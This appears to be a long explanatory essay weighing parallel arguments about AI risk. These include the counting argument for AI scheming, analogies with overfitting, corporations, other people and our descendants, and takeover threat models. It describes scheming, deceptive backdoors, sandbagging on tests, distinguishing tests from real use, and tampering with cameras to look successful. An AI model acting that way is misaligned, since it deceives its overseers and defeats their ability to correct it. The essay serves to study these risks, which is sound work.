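Goldstein and colleagues showed that networks can represent functions that overfit badly, so those functions can't be left out of the count on the grounds that no network could represent them. They trained networks with an extra term in the objective that rewarded poor performance on a separate set of examples. The resulting "poisoned" networks got almost everything right on the training data but did no better than chance on test data. In one comparison where guessing would score 50 per cent, the poisoned networks scored below 53 per cent on the test and a normally trained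 network scored 98.5 per cent. The poisoned networks' parameters were also close to those of the normally trained one, so ordinary training had passed near many bad solutions on its way to a good one.

The parallel therefore has plausible premises and a false conclusion. It is also closer to the counting argument than most parallels are to their targets. Overfitting and generalising networks do equally well on the training examples, just as schemers and honest models would earn the same reward. So a defender of the counting argument can't dismiss the parallel by saying that the training examples separate good networks from bad ones.

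### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope trace the fault in both arguments to the principle of indifference, which says to give every possible outcome the same probability if you have no reason to favour any. The rule works for the faces of a die only because people make dice so that each face comes up equally often. It fails for the angle at which a die comes to rest, since dice almost never land on a corner. The rule can also give any event a probability of one half, if you divide the future into "it happens" and "it doesn't".

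Bertrand's paradox shows the difficulty more exactly. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and we draw a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- **Choose the two ends at random.** Turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first end. The three corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if its other end falls on the arc opposite the first. The probability is 1/3.
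- **Choose a distance from the centre at random.** Pick any radius, pick a random point on it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies on the inner half of the radius. The probability is 1/2.
- **Choose the midpoint at random.** Pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has its midpoint there. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies inside a smaller circle with half the radius, which covers a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

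Each method makes all its possibilities equally likely, but the methods use different sets of possibilities. "At random" therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses how to draw the chord.

For AI systems too, you could count the functions a network might compute, the parameter settings that produce them, the programs that would do the same job, or the goals that would explain the behaviour. These counts need not agree, and in the addition example, counting functions gives a badly wrong answer.

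Some philosophers try to save the principle of indifference by restricting it. Michael Huemer proposes applying it only to the variables that explain the others. Under that restriction, the counting argument for scheming could be good even though the one for overfitting is bad. Suppose an AI's goal sits in a separate "goal slot" and drives everything else the system does. It would then be right to count goals rather than functions, which only describe behaviour.

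Belrose and Pope reject Huemer's view, but they also argue that AI systems won't have goal slots. Training a whole network for its task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts, and a system ready to pursue any goal would have to store information that is useless for its current one. Even an explicit goal might not explain much of a system's behavior. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for operations, estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Given more and more plans to choose from, it would probably pick odd ones that fool the estimator rather than start blackmailing the hospital to prevent lawsuits. In one such plan, the staff keep cleaning the room and never operate.

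Carlsmith answers that goals straightforwardly explain some behaviour. A person buys a flight to New York because they want to be there, and an AI that planned as people do would have goals in the same sense. This seems right about people and might be right about future AI systems. But a defender of the counting argument who uses Huemer's restriction has to show that goals come first in explaining the behaviour of the systems developers will train, and so far nobody has.

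### Was it reasonable to expect overfitting?

In a comment on the post, Carlsmith grants that the hazy counting argument would have led people to take overfitting seriously, and he sees nothing wrong with that. In his view, it was reasonable to think overfitting was likely before the evidence came in, even though that turned out to be false.

Carlsmith gives the example of Bob, who went to a restaurant on Saturday in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. You know nothing about his tastes. Counting the restaurants would give a probability of about 91 per cent that he ate Chinese food, though Carlsmith says only that the probability should be "hefty". You then learn that Bob went out for entertainment the week before, in a city with 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and that he played golf. Counting would have misled you about that outing,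 but it isn't clear that you should change your mind about the restaurant.

The example understates the evidence about networks, because it includes only one golf outing. Researchers have trained huge numbers of networks for many different tasks, and training keeps producing the less numerous kind of solution. If Bob had chosen the rarer entertainment every week for years, you would conclude that the number of venues has little to do with where he goes. You would then give up the 91 per cent estimate, though you still wouldn't know that he dislikes Chinese food.

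Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Refuting the counting argument can't by itself justify an estimate that low, because it removes one reason for worry without changing the other evidence. Carlsmith points out in a comment that his report contains two further arguments for scheming, which depend on the path that training takes and aren't restatements of the counting argument.

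To get near 0.1 per cent, a critic needs evidence that training actively disfavours schemers. Belrose and Pope briefly offer some. Deep networks behave rather like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to need. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, but a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. Carlsmith finds this line of research more interesting than the philosophy of indifference, and would focus less on counting arguments if it succeeded.

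The success of ordinary networks might be evidence against scheming, if the tendency that makes them generalise also works against schemers. Carlsmith asks what that tendency is. If networks tend to behave the same way in training and afterwards, a schemer arguably does too, since it pursues the same goal throughout. If they tend toward simplicity, that might even favour schemers, because schemers can have very simple goals.

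Belrose and Pope also made a parallel for the simplicity argument: an overfitting network is free to do something very simple on new examples, such as always giving the same answer, so training should favour overfitting. Carlsmith replies that fitting the training data and then switching to a constant answer isn't simple. The reply is good, and this second parallel is much weaker than the first because one of its premises is doubtful.

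Carlsmith also asks what should replace the principle of indifference. If you know only that one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer, it is tempting to say that the probability that it is Mortimer P. Snodgrass, one of the residents, is about one in a thousand. This is so even though nobody designed the town to make each resident equally likely to be the murderer. Rejecting all such reasoning would leave people with little to say about many ordinary cases.

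Carlsmith's reply successfully defends a modest form of the hazy version, which is that scheming deserves attention until somebody finds out what training favours, but not the strict version. The strict version's step from the count to the conclusion depends on the assumption that other things are equal, and the history of overfitting shows that they can be so unequal that the count hardly matters.

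### Weighting by simplicity

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, thinks the parallel rests on a miscount. In a comment, Hubinger imagines fitting a rule to data points that lie along a line. According to the overfitting argument, there is only one way to be a line but many ways to memorise the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere. Hubinger objects that there are also many ways to write a program for a line, because you can take the shortest such program and add any amount of extra text that the computer ignores.

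To count generalising and overfitting programs fairly, imagine writing an endless string of ones and zeros by tossing a coin. The probability that the string begins with a particular program of *n* bits is 2⁻ⁿ. Suppose the program for the line takes 10 bits, and memorising the points takes 20, followed by some free bits that determine what happens elsewhere. The probability of getting the line is then 1 in 1,024, and the probability of getting some memorising program is 1 in 1,048,576. The free bits give memorising no advantage, because the bits after the line program are free too. In this example, generalising is 1,024 times as likely as overfitting.

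Hubinger then applies the same method to scheming. Assume that honest and scheming models need equally long programs for understanding the world and for planning, so that only their goals differ. Let *a* be the number of bits needed for the simplest goal that leads to good behaviour without scheming. Let *l* be the number needed to give a model some long-term goal, and *b* the number needed to specify which one. The total weight of the honest models is 2⁻ᵃ. If any long-term goal will do, the total weight of the schemers is 2⁻ˡ, because the *b* bits can take any value. Schemers are therefore more probable whenever *l* is smaller than *a*.

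Suppose, purely for illustration, that *a* is 30, *l* is 20 and *b* is 15. Any one scheming goal then takes 35 bits, five more than the honest goal, so it is 2⁵, or 32, times less probable. But there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, scheming goals, so together they are 1,024 times more probable than the honest goal.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, explains the idea without mathematics in a later comment. By count, "the goal is aardvark", "the goal is abacus" and so on far outnumber "the goal is helpfulness". By length, "the goal is" is simpler than "the goal is helpfulness", and any arbitrary text that comes next can complete it. Byrnes concludes that counting and simplicity are two forms of the same argument, and that neither implies that networks will overfit.

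This version escapes the parallel, because the weighting that favours schemers also favours networks that generalise. Hubinger even treats the lack of overfitting as the main reason for worry, because if training finds simple strategies that account for a lot of data, deception may be one of them. John Wentworth similarly argues that the post refutes a common but mediocre counting argument, but not a better one. The better argument relies on the same mathematics of compression that researchers use to explain why large networks generalise.

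The repaired argument is more consistent but relies on more assumptions. The most important is that *l* is smaller than *a*, which Hubinger believes but acknowledges others could dispute. One commenter pointed out, and Hubinger agreed, that many goals besides the perfectly honest one might earn high reward without scheming, such as wanting things that closely track the reward. In the invented example, 1,024 such goals of 30 bits each would cancel the schemers' advantage. Byrnes adds that deception takes extra computation, because the system has to keep track of both the truth and its story, so training that favoured fast programs would somewhat disfavour schemers.

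Belrose objects more fundamentally that gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a network of fixed size and doesn't search through programs of different lengths, so a result about programs generated by coin tosses may not apply to it. Hubinger replies that the program model is only a simplified way to avoid mistakes in reasoning. He would be happy to count parameter settings instead, but thinks that nobody understands them well enough to do it. The repaired argument shows that someone can believe in both generalisation and scheming without contradiction, but it doesn't show that scheming is likely in real networks, because nobody has measured the quantities it depends on.

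### What is left for counting to do?

A critic of the repaired argument asked why anyone should still call it counting. Most lottery tickets lose and every ticket has the same chance, so yours will probably lose. But if you toss a bent coin 1,000 times and get 600 heads, you can be confident that it comes up heads about 60 per cent of the time, even though almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong. When some possibilities are far more probable than others, you learn little by counting them. A defender replied that you just multiply the number by the probabilities. This is correct, but the defender must then justify the probabilities separately.

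The same critic proposed a useful test, that any repaired version must not rule out what deep learning already does well. Image classifiers and speech synthesisers work, and chat assistants follow instructions in languages not used in their instruction training. In each case, astronomically many other functions would have fitted the training data. If the existence of many ways to perform well in training showed that you won't get what you want, it would also show that none of these products could exist, so the argument fails as a general objection to deep learning.

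In the original coin experiment, a game-playing agent went to the coin's usual place and ignored the coin. The critic's example was a follow-up, in which Langosco and colleagues found in 2023 that moving the coin to random places in just a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed the problem. The agent could have learned one of the bizarre rules that also fit those few episodes, which vastly outnumber the sensible ones, but it learned to go to the coin.

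Byrnes doesn't think this carries over to scheming. An agent that understands its training can have any unintended goal and still do well on every training problem by giving the answers its trainers expect. The game-playing agents were nowhere near capable of that. Byrnes accepts that counting arguments are negligible evidence of doom if such scheming is ruled out for other reasons.

This difference is relevant, and it explains why the repaired argument passes the critic's test. An image classifier has no plan that would make it classify cats correctly for the sake of some other goal. But the difference also greatly narrows the argument, which now applies only to systems that can already plan over long periods, understand their training and have goals of their own before training has finished shaping those goals. Whether training produces such systems, in that order, depends on how training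 works and can't be settled by counting. The coin result, an older finding about small agents, doesn't settle it either.

### Did researchers have to learn how to avoid overfitting?

Another commenter suspected that the parallel was unfair because its evidence came from today's networks, which generalise because people worked on overfitting and solved it. Good training methods took years to develop, and early attempts presumably went wrong in many ways, including by overfitting. Nobody has yet solved scheming, so the right comparison is with someone training networks before those methods existed, who should have expected trouble.

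The poisoned networks are partial evidence against this reply. Goldstein and colleagues had to add something to training to make networks overfit that badly, while ordinary training found a good solution among many bad ones. But ordinary training included whatever people had learned by then, so the reply still has some merit.

It also points out, as the other replies do not, that overfitting is easy to detect. Researchers can test a network on examples held out from training and change their methods if it fails, but a schemer would pass that test. So even if researchers learned to prevent overfitting by trial and error, they may be unable to learn to prevent scheming the same way.

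An argument about engineering survives the overfitting parallel. If a failure is possible, nobody knows how to prevent it, and tests don't reveal it, it isn't safe to assume that it won't happen. This is close to the hazy version of the counting argument, but it has better support because it doesn't depend on how many kinds of schemer there could be. It doesn't establish any particular probability of scheming.

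### Which space should anyone count over?

In May 2026, a discussion on LessWrong, a forum where people often debate AI risk, returned to the subject using Bertrand's paradox. The writer who started it compared choosing a space of possible goals to choosing a map. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on the usual flat map of the world, and the dangerous region in a space of goals may look large for a similar reason. The writer recommended studying the process that selects AI systems and worrying less about the size of any region.

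A defender of counting answered that the choice of space hardly matters, because in almost any reasonable space only a tiny region contains minds that value human happiness, unless that value is built into the space's description. The first writer replied that this was a counting argument about counting arguments and was open to the same objections.

The defender then proposed a more concrete space, the set of all possible parameter settings for an enormous neural network. Some settings would produce a superintelligence, but only a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly to humans. The first writer found this a more reasonable place to start, but offered a parallel about DNA. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, presumably almost none would produce one with legs, and most would produce just a blob of brain. By the same reasoning,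 an animal smarter than a mouse should be incredibly unlikely to have legs.

The parallel with legs shows that an outcome isn't necessarily improbable just because it occupies a tiny region of the possibilities. It is a weaker reply to the counting argument for scheming than the overfitting parallel, though. Legs help an animal survive, so natural selection could favour them directly, whereas a scheming model and an honest one would earn the same reward. A defender of the counting argument could accept that selection made legs common and ask what would make friendliness common. The defender can't answer the overfitting parallel in this way, because training settles on networks that generalise even though the training examples don't distinguish them from networks that overfit.

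The two writers ended up closer in their views than they had first seemed. The first writer agreed that counting gives some evidence, but weaker evidence the less the space being counted reflects how developers train systems. The defender thought that almost all the work is in finding out how the details of training change the starting probability, which would mean that the count settles very little.

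Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, makes a harsher comparison, with creationists who calculate that a working protein has roughly a one in 10⁷⁷ chance of arising at random and conclude that God must have made it. The calculation assumes that evolution draws proteins at random, when it actually changes existing ones step by step and keeps what works. Gyges likens this to denying that anyone can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long. Working proteins also resemble one another. The proteins that detect red and green light are about 96 per cent similar, so getting one from the other is fairly easy.

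Gyges finds the same mistake in some well-known arguments for AI doom. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, stressed how many minds one could specify in a trillion bits, and in 2013 he warned that a superintelligence with a "randomly generated utility function" would do nothing that people value. Gyges replies that developers start from systems they already have and train them on data that people produced, rather than picking minds at random. Gyges also finds the mistake among AI sceptics. In 2024 van Rooij and colleagues argued that no machine could learn human-like intelligence from data, partly because a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations, but that reasoning would also rule out a phone's autocorrect.

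The comparison with creationism works against anyone who reasons as if training picked a model at random, but not against Hubinger's version of the counting argument, which assumes that training strongly favours some models over others. Structure in training doesn't guarantee a good result either, because human data contains a lot of deception and a series of small changes can still produce a bad model. Gyges accepts that careless developers could cause a disaster and denies only that counting possible minds shows disaster to be nearly certain.

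### Evidence from real models

Hubinger now expects more from experiments than from theory, and cites *Sleeper Agents*, a study in which researchers deliberately trained models to behave badly when a hidden trigger appeared. Later safety training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. A critic replied that the researchers had put the behaviour there, so the study provides little evidence about whether training would produce it without anyone intending it. Hubinger agreed that "empirically disprove" was too strong a phrase for the study's evidence against the hope that training removes deception.

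Newer models have shown behaviour that looks more like scheming. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that several leading models sometimes acted covertly in controlled tests, for example by deliberately doing badly on an exam. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which a schemer would have to do.

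These findings are a better reason to worry about scheming than any count of possible goals, but they don't repair the strict counting argument. Suppose Bob did eat at a Chinese restaurant on Saturday, because his sister owns it. The other 999 Chinese restaurants had nothing to do with his choice, so someone who guessed right by counting them will be no better at guessing where he goes next.

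## Do the arguments for AI risk prove too much about corporations and human beings?

The counting argument concerns one way that an AI system could end up with dangerous goals. Two other parallels target the general case for AI risk by applying its premises to corporations or human beings instead of AI systems.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out that general case in order to look for holes in it. Grace, a researcher at the AI Impacts project, put it together largely from conversations with people who worry about AI. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The case has three steps:

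1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system will probably be goal-directed. Goal-directed systems are useful, and training may produce them even when nobody intends it.
2. The outcomes these systems aim for will probably be about as bad as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to specify human goals or how to give a system a chosen goal, and most goals would give a system a reason to seek control of everything.
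3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad. The systems will either destroy humanity quickly or gradually gain control, because they are far more intelligent than people.

Grace then rewrites the case with corporations in place of AI systems. A few lines about machine learning make no sense when applied to a company, but Grace thinks the argument doesn't depend on them. In outline, the two arguments match like this:

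| Line | Target argument | Parallel argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed | Corporations are goal-directed |
| 2 (first clear break) | What they aim for would probably be disastrous for people | What corporations aim for would probably be disastrous for people |
| 3 | They are more capable than people, so they will be able to take control | Corporations are more capable than any one person, so they will be able to take control |
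| 4 | The future will very likely be bad | The future will very likely be bad |

Corporations cause serious harm, but hardly anybody expects them to wipe out humanity. Grace anticipates the answer that corporations consist of people who can restrain them, or that they aren't smart or coherent enough to be that dangerous. She replies that the original argument then has to mention those features, so that it applies to AI systems and not to corporations. In *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a 2024 list, Grace and Nathan Young make the point more mildly and ask only for an explanation of why corporations are not an existential risk.

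### What makes a corporation different?

One proposed difference is that corporations don't pursue their goals consistently. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, gives the example of an executive who passes up a profit for fear of personal legal liability. Companies sometimes act as if they want to survive, but at other times their executives are lazy even when they face competition.

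This helps the risk argument only if AI systems will be more consistent than companies, which Grace doubts. A system could tidy a house or try to make Walmart profitable without looking for strange new ways to do it. Customers may prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

Two AI safety researchers who replied to Grace think this works only for easy tasks. If a system can do something that all of humanity has failed to do, such as prevent every disease, it must have found a new route. Many such routes involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. So the two arguments may differ at line 1, but only for AI systems that people use for very hard tasks.

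The arguments differ more clearly at line 2, because a corporation can act only through people. Arbital concedes that some companies have behaved psychopathically toward the outside world, with tobacco companies as the example. But everyone who works for a tobacco company is human and might object to being turned into paperclips. (In the paperclip maximiser thought experiment, an AI turns everything, including people, into paperclips.) A plan to kill everyone would also kill the company's directors, employees and shareholders. Punishment also falls on individuals. An executive who had a rival company's boss assassinated would face prison, while much of the benefit would go to the company.

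An AI system might have no such people inside it to object, but it would still depend on people outside it, at least at first. Grace points out that much of a person's power comes from society, which can choose whether to employ them, pay them or listen to them. People could withhold all this from AI systems. Anyone who relies on the difference in staffing therefore has to explain how AI systems would come to manage without human cooperation. The difference would also shrink if companies replaced most of their employees with AI.

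Line 3 depends on how much more capable the systems are. Grace defines a superhuman system as one somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and on that definition a large company is a fair comparison. The Manhattan Project needed a hundred thousand people for several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. An AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann would not outdo the whole project.

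Many defenders of the risk argument have in mind a system much more capable than a corporation. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between three kinds of superintelligence, based on speed, numbers and quality of thought. Companies come closest to the second kind, since they can design every part of a smartphone at once. But they aren't fast enough to write an operating system in a minute. Adding people also may not improve the quality of thought enough, since ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent Einstein's theory of general relativity.

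In *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?*, Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, uses a simple model to illustrate the limits of adding more people. Suppose the quality of one person's ideas averages 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and a company asks all its staff for an idea and uses the best. The best idea averages about 150 with 100 people and about 165 with 1,000. (Miles gives lower figures, about 125 and 135, which would fit a standard deviation of roughly 10.) Either way, the next 900 people add much less than the first 100.

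Even this overstates what companies can do, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and somebody has to recognise the best one. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that a commentator took for a mistake. Miles thinks a company of human Go players would almost certainly have rejected the move.

Companies also react slowly. They can do a great deal of work at once, but they can't respond faster than the people in them. Miles compares this to posting a disk, which carries a huge amount of data but takes days to arrive. Companies' slowness is a large part of why governments can control them. Arbital adds that an AI system might improve its own algorithms and run any number of perfectly cooperative copies of itself, while a growing company has to hire people who then need to talk to one another.

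Speed and copying are the safest of these differences to rely on, because ordinary software is already fast and easy to copy. It is less certain how well the copies would cooperate or how far self-improvement would go.

### Would more capability be enough?

The two researchers who replied to Grace restated the argument so that it no longer depends on systems that are only somewhat superhuman. They expect people to keep building more capable systems until some can overpower humanity, partly because of competition. If one party in an election uses an AI that is very good at placing advertisements, the other party needs a better one. Corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than humanity, because each employs only a small part of it and has trouble getting even its own staff to work together.

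A commenter answered with a parallel about soldiers. Weapons have made each soldier increasingly powerful. The Spanish began their conquest of the Inca Empire with 168 soldiers, and a modern force could probably do it with far fewer. By the same reasoning, a single soldier should eventually be able to take over the world. But no soldier can take over even a small city, because defences improve along with weapons and a coup requires conspirators who trust one another.

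The commenter allowed that AI systems might conspire, especially if they were copies of one another, but thought conspiring is hard in general. One of the researchers replied that conspiracy would become fairly likely at some point, and that AI would probably improve much faster than people learn to deal with it. AI systems might not need to conspire, since they could obey the law and still leave people owning an economy that no longer produces what people want. These differences are relevant, but they are also forecasts, so the soldier parallel does show that growing capability alone doesn't lead to a takeover.

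The corporation parallel refutes line 3 as Grace first states it, because being more capable than any one person clearly isn't enough to take control of the future. It doesn't refute a narrower argument about systems that outpace the rest of society and no longer need its cooperation. The history of corporations provides little evidence about such systems either way. Arbital warns against inferring that superintelligences must be harmless because corporations were, but Grace doesn't argue this. Grace still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

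### Are corporations dangerous after all?

The parallel works as an objection only if its conclusion is false, and some people think the conclusion is true. In *Feeding the Beast*, a 2021 conference poster, Leggett argues that the corporate market as a whole may already be a dangerous superintelligence. Limited liability lets investors pool their money and care only about the return. Managers have a legal duty to put shareholders first, so anyone in a company who pursues other priorities risks losing their job. Competition lets the most ruthless companies expand. Leggett concludes that the market is "almost certainly" an existential threat, because human life has value in the market only when it helps to produce a return.

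Leggett's version is stronger than Grace's at line 3, because the world market has no rival, while a single company faces rivals of its own size. Leggett's version is weaker at line 1, because a market has no plans and nobody in charge, which makes it even less like an agent than a company is. Leggett also accepts that states protect people from the market, though very imperfectly, and so has to argue that companies can buy politicians faster than voters can replace them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on existential risks from incremental progress in AI, cites Leggett's view that corporate capitalism already works against human flourishing. It also quotes Leggett's warning that where the law is weak, companies may be legally obliged to do harm if that is in their shareholders' interest.

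A reader of the 2024 list on LessWrong thought it obvious that some corporations could pose an existential risk "if left unchecked". Another reader asked whether the same checks would be available for AI. The first reader replied that they might work less well, because governments already struggle to tax multinational companies that can afford teams of accountants, and an AI could put far more intelligence into finding loopholes. This reply implies that corporations and AI systems are not equally dangerous. It treats corporations as safe enough while governments can control them, so the case for AI risk depends on whether governments can control AI.

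*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a short reply to Grace, objects to using corporations as the example. The greatest danger should come from the most powerful AI systems, so the fair comparison is with the most powerful human organisations. Governments have stockpiled nuclear weapons and come close to using them several times. Some have seized enormous power and brought disaster on millions of people. Corporations might have done the same if governments hadn't stopped them from owning nuclear weapons.

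The reply compares the problem to advising a sister Earth that has no organisations larger than a family. If its people asked whether larger ones would be safe, telling them only about companies would be a mistake. The reply concludes that the record of governments might support the risk argument or undermine it. No government has ever ruled everyone, but governments have also lacked an AI's potential speed and unlimited lifespan. The comparison with governments therefore weakens Grace's objection but does little to support the original argument.

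### Should we fear other people?

The parallel with human beings is meant to challenge the claim that slightly wrong values would be disastrous in a very powerful AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that human value is "fragile". For example, an AI with all our values except our dislike of boredom might fill the future with a single perfect experience, repeated forever.

The usual explanation is that two sets of values can agree about ordinary situations and disagree wildly about extreme ones. Scott Alexander compares this to train lines around San Francisco. The lines from Balboa Park to West Oakland all follow the same route, so it doesn't matter which one you take. After that, one line goes to Richmond and another goes in the opposite direction to Warm Springs. An AI with enough power to remake the universe would choose among extreme outcomes, where its values and ours might have nothing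 in common.

Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* applies this reasoning to people. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy to live in a machine that gave them perfect but unreal experiences, which is another of Yudkowsky's examples of a worthless future. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, agree on a great deal in everyday life with negative utilitarians, who want only to prevent suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

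The same reasoning can also be applied to our descendants, as the economist Robin Hanson has done. The three arguments match like this:

| Line | AI systems | Another living person | Our descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Their values will differ from ours | That person's values differ from ours | Their values will differ from ours |
| 2 | They will gain nearly all the power over the future | That person will gain nearly all the power (first break) | They will gain nearly all the power, because we will die |
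| 3 | Anyone who pursues slightly different values with that much power will leave almost nothing we value | The same | The same |
| 4 | The future will contain almost nothing we value | The same | The same |

For another living person, the parallel fails at line 2. Nobody expects a neighbour to take over the universe, and laws, rivals and elections exist partly to prevent this. Carlsmith therefore suggests that AI risk may be less about values than about the balance of power. People have never all shared the same values, and they live together partly by stopping any one person from becoming a dictator, whatever that person's values.

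But the comparison still tests line 3, since we can ask what would happen if a person did gain that much power. Carlsmith takes the answer to an absurd conclusion. If every small difference in values is disastrous, I can trust nobody with that power except my present self. Even my future self would be unsafe, because reading a book or falling in love might change my values slightly.

Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky's assumptions lead toward this view, though he doesn't say Yudkowsky holds it. Anyone who wants to avoid the view has to limit the claim about small differences, accept that other people would be just as dangerous, or explain why human values differ less from one another than from an AI's.

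### Which differences in values are disastrous?

Grace takes the first option and limits the claim. People's values vary, so "human values" cover a region and not a single point. If an AI's values fell inside that region, its rule might be no worse for you than rule by some other person. Grace also doubts that training would produce the kind of mistake Yudkowsky describes. A human face without a nose looks terrible, but AI systems that generate faces almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, and a person listing human values might forget boredom, but a system that learns from many examples probably wouldn't forget either.

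The two researchers who replied to Grace agree that some small differences are harmless, and give a mathematical reason. Let *U*(*s*) be the value of an outcome *s* to us, and let *V*(*s*) be its value to the AI. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If the AI picks *a*, the outcome it likes best, and the best outcome for us is *b*, then

*U*(*a*) ≥ *V*(*a*) − ε ≥ *V*(*b*) − ε ≥ *U*(*b*) − 2ε

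We therefore lose at most 2ε. If the best outcome is worth 100 to us and ε is 1, the AI's choice is worth at least 98.

One worry is that an AI's values will be almost right in most situations and completely wrong in a few. An AI trained by rewarding whatever looks good to people may learn to value an outcome in which it has tampered with the cameras so that everything looks fine. If it values that outcome above all others, it will choose it even though the outcome is worth nothing to us, however well its values match ours elsewhere. Programs that generate realistic faces don't rule this out, because they only imitate typical faces. When researchers search for the image that a face-recognising program rates most highly, the result isn't a face.

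This gives the defender a relevant difference, since almost everyone would object to the tampered cameras if they knew about them. But it doesn't cover all the human cases, because a classical utilitarian and a negative utilitarian also agree in most situations and disagree completely in a few. The camera example explains why an AI could be worse than a person, but it doesn't show that a person would be safe.

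Others accept the conclusion about people. Grace and Young's list includes "human non-alignment" as an argument for AI risk in its own right. A utilitarian, a deep ecologist and a Christian might support the same policies today, but if AI gave one of them unlimited power, the others might find the resulting future catastrophic. Accepting this isn't absurd, because most people already think it would be dangerous to give anyone unlimited power. But it changes what follows from the argument in practice, because making an AI perfectly obedient to one person wouldn't solve the problem if that person was also dangerous.

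A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that if every powerful newcomer with different values made us worse off, population growth would be bad for us, since it adds people who don't share our values and reduces our share of power. Yet the commenter doubts that anyone would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion. This parallel works well against the claim that adding agents with other values is always harmful, but it doesn't count against Carlsmith's weaker claim that people should expect poor treatment if agents entirely indifferent to them hold nearly all the power. The commenter also allows that AI systems might be warlike or band together against humans.

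The remaining reply is that people's values are closer to one another. People share similar bodies, genes, brains and upbringings, and might come to agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith objects that nobody has shown these similarities to be enough, and calls the hope for such agreement convenient and undefended. Carlsmith still thinks a great many people would do much better with the universe than a paperclip maximiser would. If that is right, line 3 is false as a general rule, and its defenders need to say which differences are disastrous and why an AI would have them.

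### Should we fear our descendants?

Hanson's version is harder to rebut, because our descendants really will take over. In his 2023 post *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, he assumes that human culture is very changeable, that it has changed at roughly the same rate as technology and the economy, and that this rate will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. It follows that our descendants will soon have very different values from ours. If the change is quick enough, some of us will still be alive, and much less powerful than they are.

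In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) restates the parallel against Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his summary of the book, nobody can predict what a mind will want once it leaves the conditions that shaped it, so powerful AI systems will want strange things and will kill us to get them. Hanson says this argument would "prove way too much", because it applies to any descendants changed by training or natural selection.

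Some people answered that AI will change faster than our descendants, or that an AI's desires are easier to reshape than a person's. Hanson expects human culture to change quickly too, and thinks culture makes people quite easy to reshape.

Yudkowsky and Soares appear to rely on their prediction that an AI's psychology will be almost completely different from anything humans evolved and then developed through culture. Hanson quotes this prediction but leaves it out of his summary. Unlike such an AI, our descendants would inherit our evolved psychology, however much their culture changed. Hanson suspects that the real disagreement is over this difference, and that Yudkowsky and Soares consider culture minor compared with DNA. Whether the parallel works therefore depends on how much of what we value comes from biology, which neither side's argument establishes.

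The argument about AI has two conclusions, and the parallel bears on them differently. One is that the AI will kill everyone now alive. Younger generations have usually been able to kill the old and take their property, but they have rarely done so. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson argues that working adults don't try to kill all the retirees because the law would punish them and because a successful massacre might encourage others to kill them in turn. He expects similar incentives to restrain AI systems, whether or not they care about us.

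In an essay on Hanson's views, Carlsmith replies that Hanson assumes these incentives will still protect people once AI systems hold most of the power. Workers also have a reason to protect retirees, because they expect to retire one day, and an AI would lack that reason. This is a good reason to fear AI more than our grandchildren, and it doesn't depend on how fast values change.

The parallel is stronger for the other conclusion, that the future will be worthless even if nobody kills us. Someone who is content to leave the future to descendants with unfamiliar values can't also say that any change in values would ruin it. They have to argue that an AI's values would be further from ours than our descendants' values, or would differ in a worse way.

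Carlsmith points out that the parallel also works in reverse. If we would find our descendants' values worthless even after understanding them fully, we would have a reason to influence their values too, and no less reason to worry about AI. Hanson asks whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. We are, but people whose only aim was to increase suffering would be equally glad that nobody had changed their values. Carlsmith thinks we should ask whether the Greeks would have been glad. If we could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, he would have had no reason to regret that later generations abolished it.

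## What do comparisons with failed predictions and with evolution show?

Other parallels use the outcomes of past cases to support conclusions about AI. Sceptics point to earlier warnings that did not come true. People who worry about AI point to evolution, which favoured ancestors who left many descendants but produced people who use contraception. These outcomes are well known, so a listener who can't follow the technical dispute can still follow the comparison.

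### People were afraid of coffee too

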